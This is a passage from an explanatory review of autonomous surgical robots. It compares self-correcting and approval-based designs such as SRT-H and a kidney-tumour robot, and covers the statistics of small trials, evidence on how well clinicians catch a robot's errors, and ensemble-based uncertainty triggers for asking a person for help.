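where T is the length of a breath, d the distance to the tissue, v the speed of the tool, and n the number of the first pause that the tool can still reach. For example, a tool 20 millimetres away that moves at 5 millimetres a second needs 4 seconds. If it is already 1 second into a breath, it can't arrive by the next pause, so it waits another 3.6 seconds and arrives at the one after.

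Once the tool had arrived and the tissue lay inside its jaw, the robot waited until the end of the next breath to fire. This delay gave the operator about four seconds to check the position. An operator who needed longer could presumably let a breath pass and approve the shot for the next pause. Even if every approval took one extra breath, this would add about a minute and a half to a join of 21 or 22 stitches. Saeidi and colleagues don't report the approval time separately, but on this estimate the approvals would have been among the least time-consuming parts of the oversight.

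If the operator approves the tissue's position early, the tissue could move in the few seconds before the needle goes through it. The jaw already surrounds the bowel, which limits its movement, but the edge could still slip. A cautious design would cancel the approval if a marker moved or if the robot missed the next pause.

The operator also relied on the software to recognize the pause. In 60 sample breaths from live pigs, it identified the start and end of the pause correctly 90 per cent of the time. Some of the errors may have been harmless, since the pause lasts more than twice as long as the shot. But an operator could approve a good position and still get a bad stitch if the robot fired while the bowel was moving.

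## When can a robot correct its own mistakes, and when must a person check first?

In live pigs, STAR's operator had to correct the robot's aim for about a third of the stitches. Two later robots handle such errors differently. SRT-H, which clips and cuts in gallbladder surgery, corrects its own aim without human approval, while the kidney-tumour robot of Kilmer and colleagues must wait for a person to approve the path before cutting. Three researchers, including Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins, worked on both, so the difference probably reflects the mistakes each robot can make more than rival views of autonomy.

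### Two policies and a flag

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot controlled by two neural networks, which roboticists call policies because they turn what the robot observes into what it does next. Every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy uses the five latest pictures from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) to produce a task instruction and a corrective instruction, both in words, and a yes-or-no correction flag. The task instruction might be to place the second clip on the left tube, and the corrective one to move the right gripper away. The flag determines which instruction goes to the low-level policy, which also receives pictures from small cameras on the instruments and generates about two seconds of arm movement.

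In one of the team's videos, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes when it should have held only one. In such a case, the flag switches on and the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction instead of the task instruction. Once the aim looks right, the flag switches off and the robot goes back to placing the clip.

The robot learned to correct its mistakes from demonstrations by people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, steered the robot. For a recovery demonstration, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and recorded how they moved it back. To spare the tissue, they mostly used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. The recovery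 demonstrations therefore teach the robot to fix its aim before it does anything permanent, but not what to do about a duct it has already cut.

The *SRT-H* project page (2025) justifies this approach by the length of the operation. If each of the robot's 17 tasks had a 98 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the robot would complete only about 71 per cent of operations (0.98^17). The team considers it more realistic to build a robot that recovers from "small, non-critical mistakes" than one that never makes any.

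In the test, SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, with no human correction. It corrected itself an average of six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved less and its movements were smoother.

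The correction flag was right 95 per cent of the time, but the corrective instruction, which the policy picks from 18 options, was right only 70 per cent of the time. That was good enough here because the robot could try again three seconds later, and a wrong nudge beside the duct usually delays the robot by only a few seconds. If the errors were independent, three wrong corrections in a row would happen less than 3 per cent of the time. This reasoning does not apply to closing the scissors, because the robot cannot retry a cut.

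Kim and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time. They tested it without the corrective instructions, the instrument cameras, a later round of training for the high-level policy, and the division into two levels. They conclude that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from poor positions. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three tasks without the instrument cameras. The robot placed the first clip in all three attempts, but placed the third clip and cut through the duct in two of three attempts each.

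Two failures are too few to measure how much the cameras matter, but they show that self-correction can't always make up for missing information. The cameras were meant to improve the robot's depth perception. Even in the full system, only the low-level policy receives their images, so an error visible only in those images can't trigger the flag.

### What people had settled before the robot started

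SRT-H starts after the dissection. Hansen and colleagues explain that people first cleared the triangle of Calot on each training organ and obtained the critical view of safety. They excluded about 10 per cent of the organs, for example because the artery crossed the duct or branched, which left only organs with two clearly separate tubes. The eight test organs were presumably prepared similarly.

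The robot's tasks refer to a "left tube", typically the cystic duct, and a "right tube". The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut. It hardly has to identify the duct, because people settled that when they dissected and positioned the organ.

In patients, the most important decision is which duct to clip and cut. Way and colleagues traced most of the bile duct injuries they studied to surgeons who mistook the common duct for the cystic duct. SRT-H's correction flag would probably give little protection against that mistake. If the dissection had exposed the wrong duct, the clip applier could be centred on it and the flag would stay off. Zbinden and colleagues' simulation generates video of the predicted results of the robot's movements, and in some of the failures it produced, the robot cut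 the wrong tube. Neither these simulated errors nor a test on organs with two well-separated tubes shows how often the real robot would do this.

### A robot that waits for approval

Kilmer and colleagues built their kidney robot around a state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and explicit conditions for moving from one to the next. Its 15 states range from photographing the kidney to returning the arms to their starting positions. After planning a cut, the robot shows the path on a screen and waits. It cuts if the supervisor approves the plan, and takes a new picture and plans again if the supervisor rejects it.

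The robot uses neural networks trained in simulation to locate a tumour hidden by margin tissue. The team uses a CT scan to build a three-dimensional model of the tumour, a 6-millimetre margin and the rest of the kidney. Software then simulates about 10,000 versions of that kidney, cut to different depths and pulled in different ways, and a virtual camera records the visible surface of each. One network, trained on these examples, guides the deeper cuts beneath the tumour. Another, trained on the uncut kidney, guides the first cut, a ring around the tumour.

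The robot has four layers of protection:

- An assistant can block commands to the arms and unplug the electrosurgical tool.
- The supervisor can halt the arms from the computer, and the cutting arm starts to brake within two thousandths of a second.
- The software limits speed to 2 millimetres per second in tissue, 5 near it and 60 in free space.
- The supervisor has to approve every cutting plan before the arm moves.

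Kilmer and colleagues call plan approval the main safeguard against unintended cuts. The other safeguards limit the harm if something goes wrong after approval. Stopping the robot completely takes two people, because the supervisor halts its movement but the assistant has to cut the power.

If the needle moves at 2 millimetres per second and starts at the outer edge of a margin that really is 6 millimetres thick, the supervisor has about three seconds to notice a problem and react. In the finished operations, however, the thinnest part of the margin averaged 2.2 millimetres, which the needle would cross in just over a second. The only emergency halt in the experiments came when the needle got too close to the vacuum gripper, which anyone watching could see, whereas a supervisor can't see the needle approaching a hidden tumour.

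The robot succeeded in all eight phantom operations. The average margin was 6.4 millimetres, and the average error, ignoring direction, was 1.6 millimetres. The supervisors approved 77 cutting plans and rejected 20, about one in five. They rejected none in two of the operations and eight in another.

A surgeon also removed all four tumours from the same kidney models, taking under four minutes for each, while the robot took 12. The surgeon removed less than half as much healthy tissue but left thinner margins, averaging only 0.6 millimetres at the closest point. The surgeon had no target margin, so the comparison doesn't show which of them cut more accurately.

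### The argument from invisible errors

Kilmer and colleagues deliberately avoided a robot like SRT-H. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A single cut into the tumour can spoil the whole operation.
2. Often nobody can see such an error until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.
3. The error may be impossible to correct, because cancer cells may already have spread or stayed behind.
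4. A robot that relies on recovery has to detect an error before it can correct it.
5. The robot therefore has to get every cut right the first time, and a person should be able to stop a bad plan before the robot carries it out.

Not every surgical error is hidden or permanent. Surgeons sometimes use fluorescent dye after removing a tumour to look for remaining cancer, so they can catch some errors at once. But an error that nobody detects will go unrepaired, even if the repair would be easy, and a permanent error can't be repaired even if someone detects it. Human surgeons also face this risk. They leave tumour at the cut surface in 5.5 per cent of partial nephrectomies, according to figures that Kilmer and colleagues cite.

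The argument slightly misrepresents SRT-H, though, because in the project's videos the robot corrects its aim before the clip closes, so it also prevents errors instead of repairing them. The more important difference is that cameras can show the position of a clip applier around a tube but not the distance from a needle to a buried tumour. Self-correction makes sense when the robot's sensors can detect the mistake and trying again does no harm.

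Kilmer and colleagues contrast tumour removal with clipping, where they say errors are visible. A clip in the wrong position is a visible error, but a well-placed clip on the wrong duct is not. Most of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' study finished operating without suspecting an injury. By Kilmer and colleagues' reasoning, SRT-H should be free to adjust its aim, but a person should confirm which tube is the duct before the first clip.

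The premises show that something has to check the cut in advance, but not that a person has to do it. A fixed rule can do part of this checking. The software in *ArthroCut* blocks any command to cut bone until the robot has issued a valid command to align the tool. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a limit on joint movement stopped the robot in the fourth rabbit before the learned policy had moved anything. Rules like these are not affected by fatigue or distraction, but they restrict the order of actions or the movement of the arm. Neither rule can establish that the tissue in front of the tool is the right tissue. In the other three rabbits, the learned policy fired the electrosurgical tool for three to five seconds, so the question of whether the tissue is right already applies to live animals.

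### Approving a picture that the robot drew

A supervisor can approve a dangerous path if the network has marked the tumour in the wrong place. Kilmer and colleagues partly tested this, though for a different reason.

For comparison, Kilmer and colleagues tried a version that inferred the anatomy only once, at the start, and then assumed that the tumour and margin kept their shape and moved with the gripper. A person supervised these operations too. The robot cut into the tumour in three of four attempts, and the supervisor halted the other. The researchers think the margin tissue stretched when the gripper pulled on it, so the robot underestimated how much margin it still had to cut around. This isn't a fair test of human vigilance, because the supervisor could not ask for an updated picture and the researchers presumably wanted to see how the method would perform, but supervision did not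 prevent the robot from cutting into the tumour when its plan relied on outdated anatomy.

In the main version, supervisors used the approval step to request a new plan when the inferred anatomy differed substantially from the kidney they could see. The mismatch came from stray background points in the camera data, which can cause large errors in the network's output. When the team switched off a step that trims the edges of the kidney's outline, the average error in locating the tumour's centre rose from 2.1 to 13.2 millimetres.

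A supervisor has a good chance of spotting a tumour drawn 13 millimetres from the visible bulge, at least until margin tissue covers the bulge. Small errors matter less because the margin allows for them. The dangerous errors are large enough to use up 6 millimetres of margin but small enough to look plausible on the screen. The team measured the network's accuracy during deep cutting in only 16 scenes, too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

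The robot never carried out the 20 rejected plans, so nobody knows how many would have hit the tumour. Some rejections may have been unnecessary, and rejections took time. On two copies of the same kidney model, the operation took about 10 minutes with one rejection and nearly 18 with eight, or roughly a minute for each additional rejection. The gripper also lost its hold three times on this model, which may explain part of the delay.

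### Evidence from outside the network

A second source of evidence is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The supervisors' direct view of the kidney meets this condition for errors at the surface, which is probably why they could catch the stray points. It is much less useful for errors below the surface. For example, if the tumour has grown since the CT scan, the network will still draw it at its old size, and the growth may not be visible at the surface.

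Ultrasound could show the growth, because it images the inside of the kidney during the operation. But repeated scans would prolong the operation, and the cuts leave pockets of air that interfere with the image. Fluorescence imaging is less suited to measuring depth, because its signal passes through only a few millimetres of tissue and varies in strength with how much dye the tissue absorbs. Kilmer and colleagues also suggest that a robot could feel for tumours that lie mostly inside the kidney.

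They propose using ultrasound and fluorescence both as extra inputs to the network and as a check that warns the surgeon when the images don't match the network's output. These uses partly conflict, because once the network has used an ultrasound image to draw the tumour, a match between the drawing and that image is much weaker evidence that the drawing is right. It would be safer to keep at least one measurement out of the network and show it to the supervisor next to the plan. The team also suggests using the network's own uncertainty estimates to trigger replanning, but those come from the same network and the same camera data.

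Independent evidence is also useful only if someone reads it correctly. An X-ray of the bile ducts doesn't depend on the endoscope, but the surgeons in Way and colleagues' study misread most of the X-rays that showed an injury.

### What eight successes can show

SRT-H and the kidney robot both succeeded in eight out of eight operations. A perfect score is encouraging, but with so few attempts it is compatible with a high failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p* and the operations are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound:

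*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

So the true failure rate could be as high as about 31 per cent.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible (95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|
| 4 (the surgeon in the kidney comparison) | 53 per cent |
| 8 (SRT-H, and the kidney robot) | 31 per cent |
| 53 | 5.5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 998 | 0.3 per cent |

Counting cuts instead of operations gives an upper bound of 3.8 per cent on the failure rate per cut, based on 77 successful cuts. Each operation needs nearly ten cuts, so at that rate about 31 per cent of operations would include a failed cut. Kilmer and colleagues also point out that the cuts within an operation aren't independent, because each one changes the shape of the tissue for the next. The eight operations aren't fully independent either, because the robot operated twice on copies of each of four kidneys.

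Small experiments can reveal large differences. The kidney robot succeeded eight times out of eight when it updated its picture of the anatomy and never when it didn't, an unlikely result if updating made no difference. Showing that a robot is safe enough for patients takes far more operations. The kidney robot would need 53 successes in a row to show that it leaves tumour behind less often than the 5.5 per cent reported for surgeons. SRT-H would need to operate on nearly 1,000 gallbladders without a major bile duct injury to show that its injury rate is below the comparison rate of about 0.3 per cent, and those gallbladders would have to include the kinds of anatomy that the team excluded.

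## How well do supervising clinicians catch a robot's errors?

The kidney robot's main safeguard is a supervisor who approves every cutting path, and this safeguard depends on how well the supervisor spots bad paths. Nobody seems to have measured how often surgeons spot an autonomous robot's bad plans during real operations. In the most similar laboratory experiments, people got more than a quarter of their approval decisions wrong.

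*Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* reports that every participant expected the surgeon to be in the room even if the robot did the operating. Participants also raised the risk that surgeons would rely on the robot too much.

### Accepting or rejecting a robot's aim

Most research on surgeons and autonomous robots does not measure how often surgeons miss a robot's errors. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, read 96 papers in full and excluded 41 because they reported nothing about the people working with the robot. The 32 studies they kept mostly measured task time, workload and comfort, and about 70 per cent were about robots that move the camera. The results were generally favourable, as they were in *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, where a robot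 that suctioned blood made the task faster and less mentally demanding. But a low workload is ambiguous, because a supervisor who has stopped checking the robot would report it too. *RFM-HRI* (March 2026), a paper on failures of medical robots, still listed as an open question whether experience of failures leads clinical teams to rely on a robot appropriately or too much.

*Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, is the experiment closest to approving a surgical robot's next step, though it tested university volunteers rather than surgeons. The volunteers saw X-rays of a spine on which software had overlaid a CT scan, and had to accept or reject the match before a needle went into a vertebra. One group worked in an office. The other sat in a mock operating room, where a robot arm carried out a needle movement over a draped dummy whenever they accepted. The analysis covered nine people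 in each group, who each judged six images.

The volunteers were right 73 per cent of the time in the mock operating room and 70 per cent of the time in the office. Those in the operating room, next to the robot, clicked about twice as much to inspect the images and rated themselves as more careful and their decisions as more consequential, but they were not measurably more accurate. The groups were small, so the true effect of the realistic setting could be anything from 14 percentage points worse to 20 points better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that supervisors will catch errors as long as they take the job seriously. The paper doesn't define which answer it counts as positive, so its figures only show that the volunteers accepted somewhere between 17 and 43 per cent of the bad matches.

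A second opinion from software helped, but less than one might expect. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, gave five engineers a similar task with images of the pelvis. Accuracy was as follows:

| Who judged the match | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 55 per cent |
| Engineers who saw the AI's verdict | 71 per cent |
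| Engineers who saw the verdict and an explanation | 68 per cent |
| AI alone | 76 per cent |

The engineers often followed the AI when it was wrong. They scored lower than it did, so they must also have sometimes overruled it when it was right. Explanations made them trust it more without making them more accurate overall. The AI accepted about a quarter of the bad matches, so it could not replace a good supervisor. Each engineer judged only 12 images per condition, so the gap between 71 and 68 per cent is very weak evidence of a real difference.

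A better display may help supervisors catch errors. Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023), in *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, found that the way software displays a match between 2D and 3D images affects how well people judge it. Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, used eye-tracking data and found that people whose eyes stopped at more points made smaller errors. An eye tracker might one day flag approvals given after a single glance, though looking at more points may be a sign of good judgement rather than its cause.

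### Looking away, then taking over

If a robot keeps going unless someone stops it, the supervisor has to watch it continuously. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls this a large burden, because the supervisor also has to predict what the robot will do next.

People tend to watch less closely when failures are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent. The kidney robot's supervisors probably rejected plans often enough to stay in the habit of looking for faults. With a better robot, a supervisor might see months of good plans before the first bad one.

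Automation can also make surgery safer while leaving the surgeon less aware of the anatomy. In simulated ear surgery, 14 novices used a drill that stopped automatically near protected structures. They caused no injuries to these structures with the automatic stop and three without it. But with the stop, they answered fewer questions about the patient's anatomy correctly (1.0 out of 3, compared with 1.6), although three other measures of awareness showed no clear difference. They also took 100 minutes instead of 64, largely because the drill often stopped for technical reasons and they had to look up from the microscope to find out why.

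When a robot hands over control, the person has to work out what is happening before they can respond usefully. The best measurement of this at a surgical console comes from a driving experiment. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, fitted a da Vinci console with a steering wheel and pedals. Fifteen drivers typed text messages with their heads outside the viewer while a simulated car drove itself. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. In half of the scenarios, the pedestrian was safely on the pavement.

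The drivers took about 2.8 seconds to make their first control movement, nearly all the time they had. The kidney robot's longest reaction window is also about 2.8 seconds. Many of the drivers crashed, mostly into the kerb, and crashes were most common when the alarm was false and another car was approaching. A surgeon who reacts to a false alarm by pulling an instrument away could likewise tear tissue that was in no danger.

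The drivers understood the situation better and crashed less in later scenarios, but practice didn't make them react faster. In the last two scenarios, drivers who understood the situation better also had fewer collisions, while reaction speed made no clear difference. Every scenario took place on the same stretch of road, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering it.

Levendovics and colleagues cite times of up to 25.7 seconds for drivers to take over from an automated car, even when there is no emergency. A surgeon would usually have more to work out than a driver, including which structures the robot has already freed, what it is holding under tension, and whether the last clip closed properly. A surgical robot that hands over control therefore needs to be able to hold still safely for at least 25.7 seconds.

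Experience also affects when people intervene. In the non-surgical study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices responded to obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, and stepped in earlier than experienced users, who waited until the robot was closer to failure. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but in surgery it could leave too little time to prevent an injury.

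### When confirmation becomes a habit

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist already gives operating teams a confirmation routine. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the procedure and the site. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same period may have contributed.

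A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), found almost no change. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have reduced the odds of death by up to 20 per cent, but the data rule out anything like the halving seen in 2009.

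The eight hospitals in the earlier study volunteered and had local teams to train their staff, while the Ontario hospitals adopted checklists as the province began requiring public reports on checklist use. The Ontario hospitals reported using them in more than 90 per cent of operations. A hospital can't tell from the number of completed checklists whether staff thought about what they were checking. The surgeons in Tel Aviv who recorded inadequate critical views as adequate had also completed their paperwork.

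Drug warnings show what happens when clinicians have to respond to a computer's requests for confirmation many times a day. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) checked a sample of overrides in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* and found that about half were appropriate. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed many pointless warnings will probably dismiss the next one faster.

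The same could easily happen with a surgical robot. Suppose that one in 100 of its plans is bad and that the supervisor judges them as accurately as the volunteers in the mock operating room did. The supervisor would reject between 23 and 31 of every 100 plans, and only about 3 per cent of those rejections would be correct. A supervisor who found that almost every rejection had wasted the team's time would start to approve more plans. That would speed up the operation and usually do no harm.

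### Anchoring on the machine's answer

A displayed answer can also change what an attentive expert sees. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
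|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Someone who sees a suggested grade first tends to look for features that fit it and to settle on a grade close to it. Inattention alone doesn't explain the radiologists' errors, since grading the image was their whole task. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A surgeon who sees a tube labelled "cystic duct" could likewise look for features that fit the label. The surgeons in Way and colleagues' study similarly kept finding evidence for their own first mistake.

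In a simulated intensive care unit, doctors rejected most of the unsafe AI recommendations for fluids and blood pressure drugs. They had written their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, which may have made a dangerous dose stand out. A surgeon who is shown a robot's finished cutting path usually hasn't drawn one of their own to compare it with.

### Supervisors who rarely operate

Surgeons get that kind of independent judgement from operating, so supervising robots could gradually weaken it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely discussed evidence. It covers 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations done without the software.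 The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

The study doesn't prove that three months of AI made experienced doctors worse. They may have come to depend on the software's prompts and searched less well without them, but nobody had randomly assigned patients to the two periods, or to examinations with and without the software. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with the software, the detection rate was only 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had it. That is hard to explain by loss of skill alone, and suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. The study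 is a good reason to run a randomized trial.

The ear surgery researchers also ran a test closer to surgical training. They had 21 medical students practise five operations, with about half of the students using the self-stopping drill, and then had them all operate without it. Neither group injured a protected structure in the final test, and the drill had no significant effect on how well the students learned. This is mildly reassuring about safety aids, but the students did all the drilling themselves, and someone who mostly approves a robot's plans would get far less practice.

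A supervisor who seldom operates would probably become a worse judge of the robot's work. A surgeon who dissects every week knows how firmly inflamed tissue resists and how often a duct is in an unexpected place, and can notice when a plan doesn't suit the patient's anatomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes the danger as a drift from active reasoning to "passive confirmation", and proposes testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is removed.

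A surgeon who mainly supervises would also be worse at taking over from the robot. The robot would handle the easy cases, so the surgeon would get little practice before having to take over a difficult one partway through. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that an operator needs more skill than usual to step in when the machine fails. There is no direct evidence yet from surgery, because hardly any surgeons mainly supervise.

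### Remedies that researchers have tested

Research on drug warnings gives some support for having robots ask clinicians for approval less often. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American medical centres that used the same information on dangerous drug combinations. One graded its warnings by severity and the other displayed them all alike. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of the moderately severe warnings at the centre that graded them and 10 per cent at the other. The centres may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the case for having a surgical robot ask about the clip on the duct and not about every small burn.

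Better timing of the robot's questions might also help. The suction robot measured the surgeon's mental workload from brain signals and eye movements, with about 80 per cent accuracy, and stepped in when the workload was high. A robot could use the same signals to hold non-urgent questions until the workload falls. Occasional questions needn't damage trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), an experiment unrelated to surgery, people's average trust rating was 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 7.0 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed.

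Offering alternatives could stop people from accepting a plan just because it is the only one on the screen. STAR's operator could choose between two planned rows of stitches, but the team never compared this with showing one. The choice would not have exposed an error in the robot's picture of the bowel, because both plans came from the same image. Two plans help most if they are based on different assumptions, such as two plausible positions for the edge of a tumour.

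The most promising idea is to make supervisors commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the method made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. People may also dislike this approach. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made decisions about food with an AI's help. Designs that forced them to think first reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

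The clinician's independence from the software is still valuable if the robot moves only when the two agree. Suppose each misses a quarter of the bad plans. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one bad plan in 16 (0.25 × 0.25). If the clinician just follows the software, one in four gets through. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon could mark the cystic duct on the screen before the robot displays its own label, and the robot would stop if the two didn't match. This would add a few seconds at the point in the operation where the check matters most. It would also stop the robot more often when its label was right, and it wouldn't help if the same misleading dissection had led both to mark the wrong structure.

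Checklists can help after someone has noticed a fault. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* describes a randomized trial in which 31 surgeons and trainees dealt with simulated da Vinci malfunctions. Those with a checklist reported a lower workload and resolved the third fault, where the improvement was clearest, 43 per cent faster. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a display for drone operators who have lost track of events, which replays the last few moments or marks them on a timeline. While the surgeon prepares to take over, a surgical version could show the last three things the robot cut or clipped.

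Supervisors also need practice with failures, but a good robot will rarely fail. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to report how often clinicians override or change a robot's proposals. These reports would be useful, but a low rate could mean either that the plans were good or that nobody was checking them. A hospital could find out which by mixing known bad plans into simulator sessions and counting how many its surgeons approve.

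## Can a robot tell when it should stop and ask?

A supervisor has to watch a robot all the time if it never asks for help, but will probably start approving by habit if it asks about everything. To avoid both problems, researchers have tried to build robots that estimate their own uncertainty and ask only when they are about to fail. These robots catch many failures, especially in situations unlike those they were trained on, but they also raise many false alarms and cannot flag a mistake when their estimated uncertainty is low.

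### Fixed triggers

The simplest kind of robot-initiated request follows a rule that a designer wrote in advance, so the robot does not need to estimate uncertainty. The rule may be based on a measured change, as in STAR, which suggested a new plan when a marker had moved more than 3 millimetres. It may also require the robot to stop every time it reaches a particular step, such as placing the first clip.

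The appendix-removing robot in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* worked under several fixed rules, including one that would have aborted the run if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its pivot point, where it enters the body. The error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres while the learned policy was in control. The surgeon pressed a key to signal each phase of the operation, so the robot didn't have to detect it. Before handing over control, the surgeon compared the starting position with the training demonstrations on six measurements. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six were within the demonstrated range, so a rule requiring all six would have blocked both.

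A hospital can inspect and test a fixed rule, but the rule covers only the situations its designer thought of. A limit on marker movement, for example, doesn't address an unexpected bleed. Requests based on uncertainty are supposed to cover the rest. Lee and colleagues include them in their definition of a level 4 robot, which may hand over control or ask for more information when its uncertainty exceeds safe limits. The same definition requires the robot to be able to finish the procedure even if the surgeon doesn't step in. It is hard to see how a robot could meet that requirement if it made the request because it could no longer guarantee safety.

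### Disagreement among five networks

A neural network normally proposes an action with no measure of how reliable it is. Engineers can estimate reliability by training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. In situations that resemble the training data, the networks should give similar answers because they all learned to fit the same data. Their answers tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations.

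Thompson, Koe and colleagues tested this on soft tissue in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their robot had to pull a piece of tissue into a given shape. Each of five networks received a three-dimensional picture of the tissue, the desired shape and the point where the robot held the tissue, and proposed a movement of the gripper. The robot made the average of the five movements. The uncertainty about position was the average squared distance between the individual proposals and that average:

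Var = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − p̄|²

Here N is the number of networks, pᵢ is the change in position that network i proposes, and p̄ is the average proposal. Suppose the five networks propose moving 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 millimetres in the same direction. The average is 10 and the variance is 0.4. If they propose 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 millimetres, the average is still 10, but the variance is 35.6. The robot would make the same movement in both cases, but it would have much more reason to ask first in the second. The team calculated a similar figure for rotation from the angles between the networks' proposals and the ensemble's.

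The researchers trained the networks only on 11,566 simulated examples of a robot deforming a box-shaped object. With a good grip and a simple goal, the real robot succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken. It succeeded in only one of 15 trials in which it had a poor grip, an unfamiliar piece of tissue, or a goal that required several different movements, such as a fold. The researchers also tried Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation because it switches off random parts of a single network and compares the results. With this method, the robot failed all ten easy trials.

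The variance itself was a poor guide to success because, in 30 trials on chicken, it was spread over much the same range whether the robot succeeded or failed. Its initial change separated the two groups better, since the variance usually fell more steeply at the start of successful trials. The team measured the separation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For position, the divergence was 0.36 for the raw variance and 3.11 for the initial change. For rotation, the figures were 0.51 and 4.08.

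A plausible explanation is that several ways to begin are often reasonable, so the networks' outputs differ at first even when the task is easy. If the first pull brings the tissue closer to a familiar shape, the outputs become more similar. But the robot can calculate this change only by comparing two successive steps, so it has presumably already moved the tissue a little before it can decide whether to ask. That is acceptable for a gentle pull, but not for firing a needle or closing scissors, which have no harmless first step.

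### Forty trials on chicken and beef

Thompson and colleagues used the 30 trials to choose how far the variance had to fall, then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef. If the variance didn't fall far enough, the robot asked for help and a person steered it through the rest of the task. The researchers tested a threshold for position, a threshold for rotation, and a stricter rule under which the robot asked for help if either threshold was violated.

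| Threshold | Failures caught | Missed failures | False alarms | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

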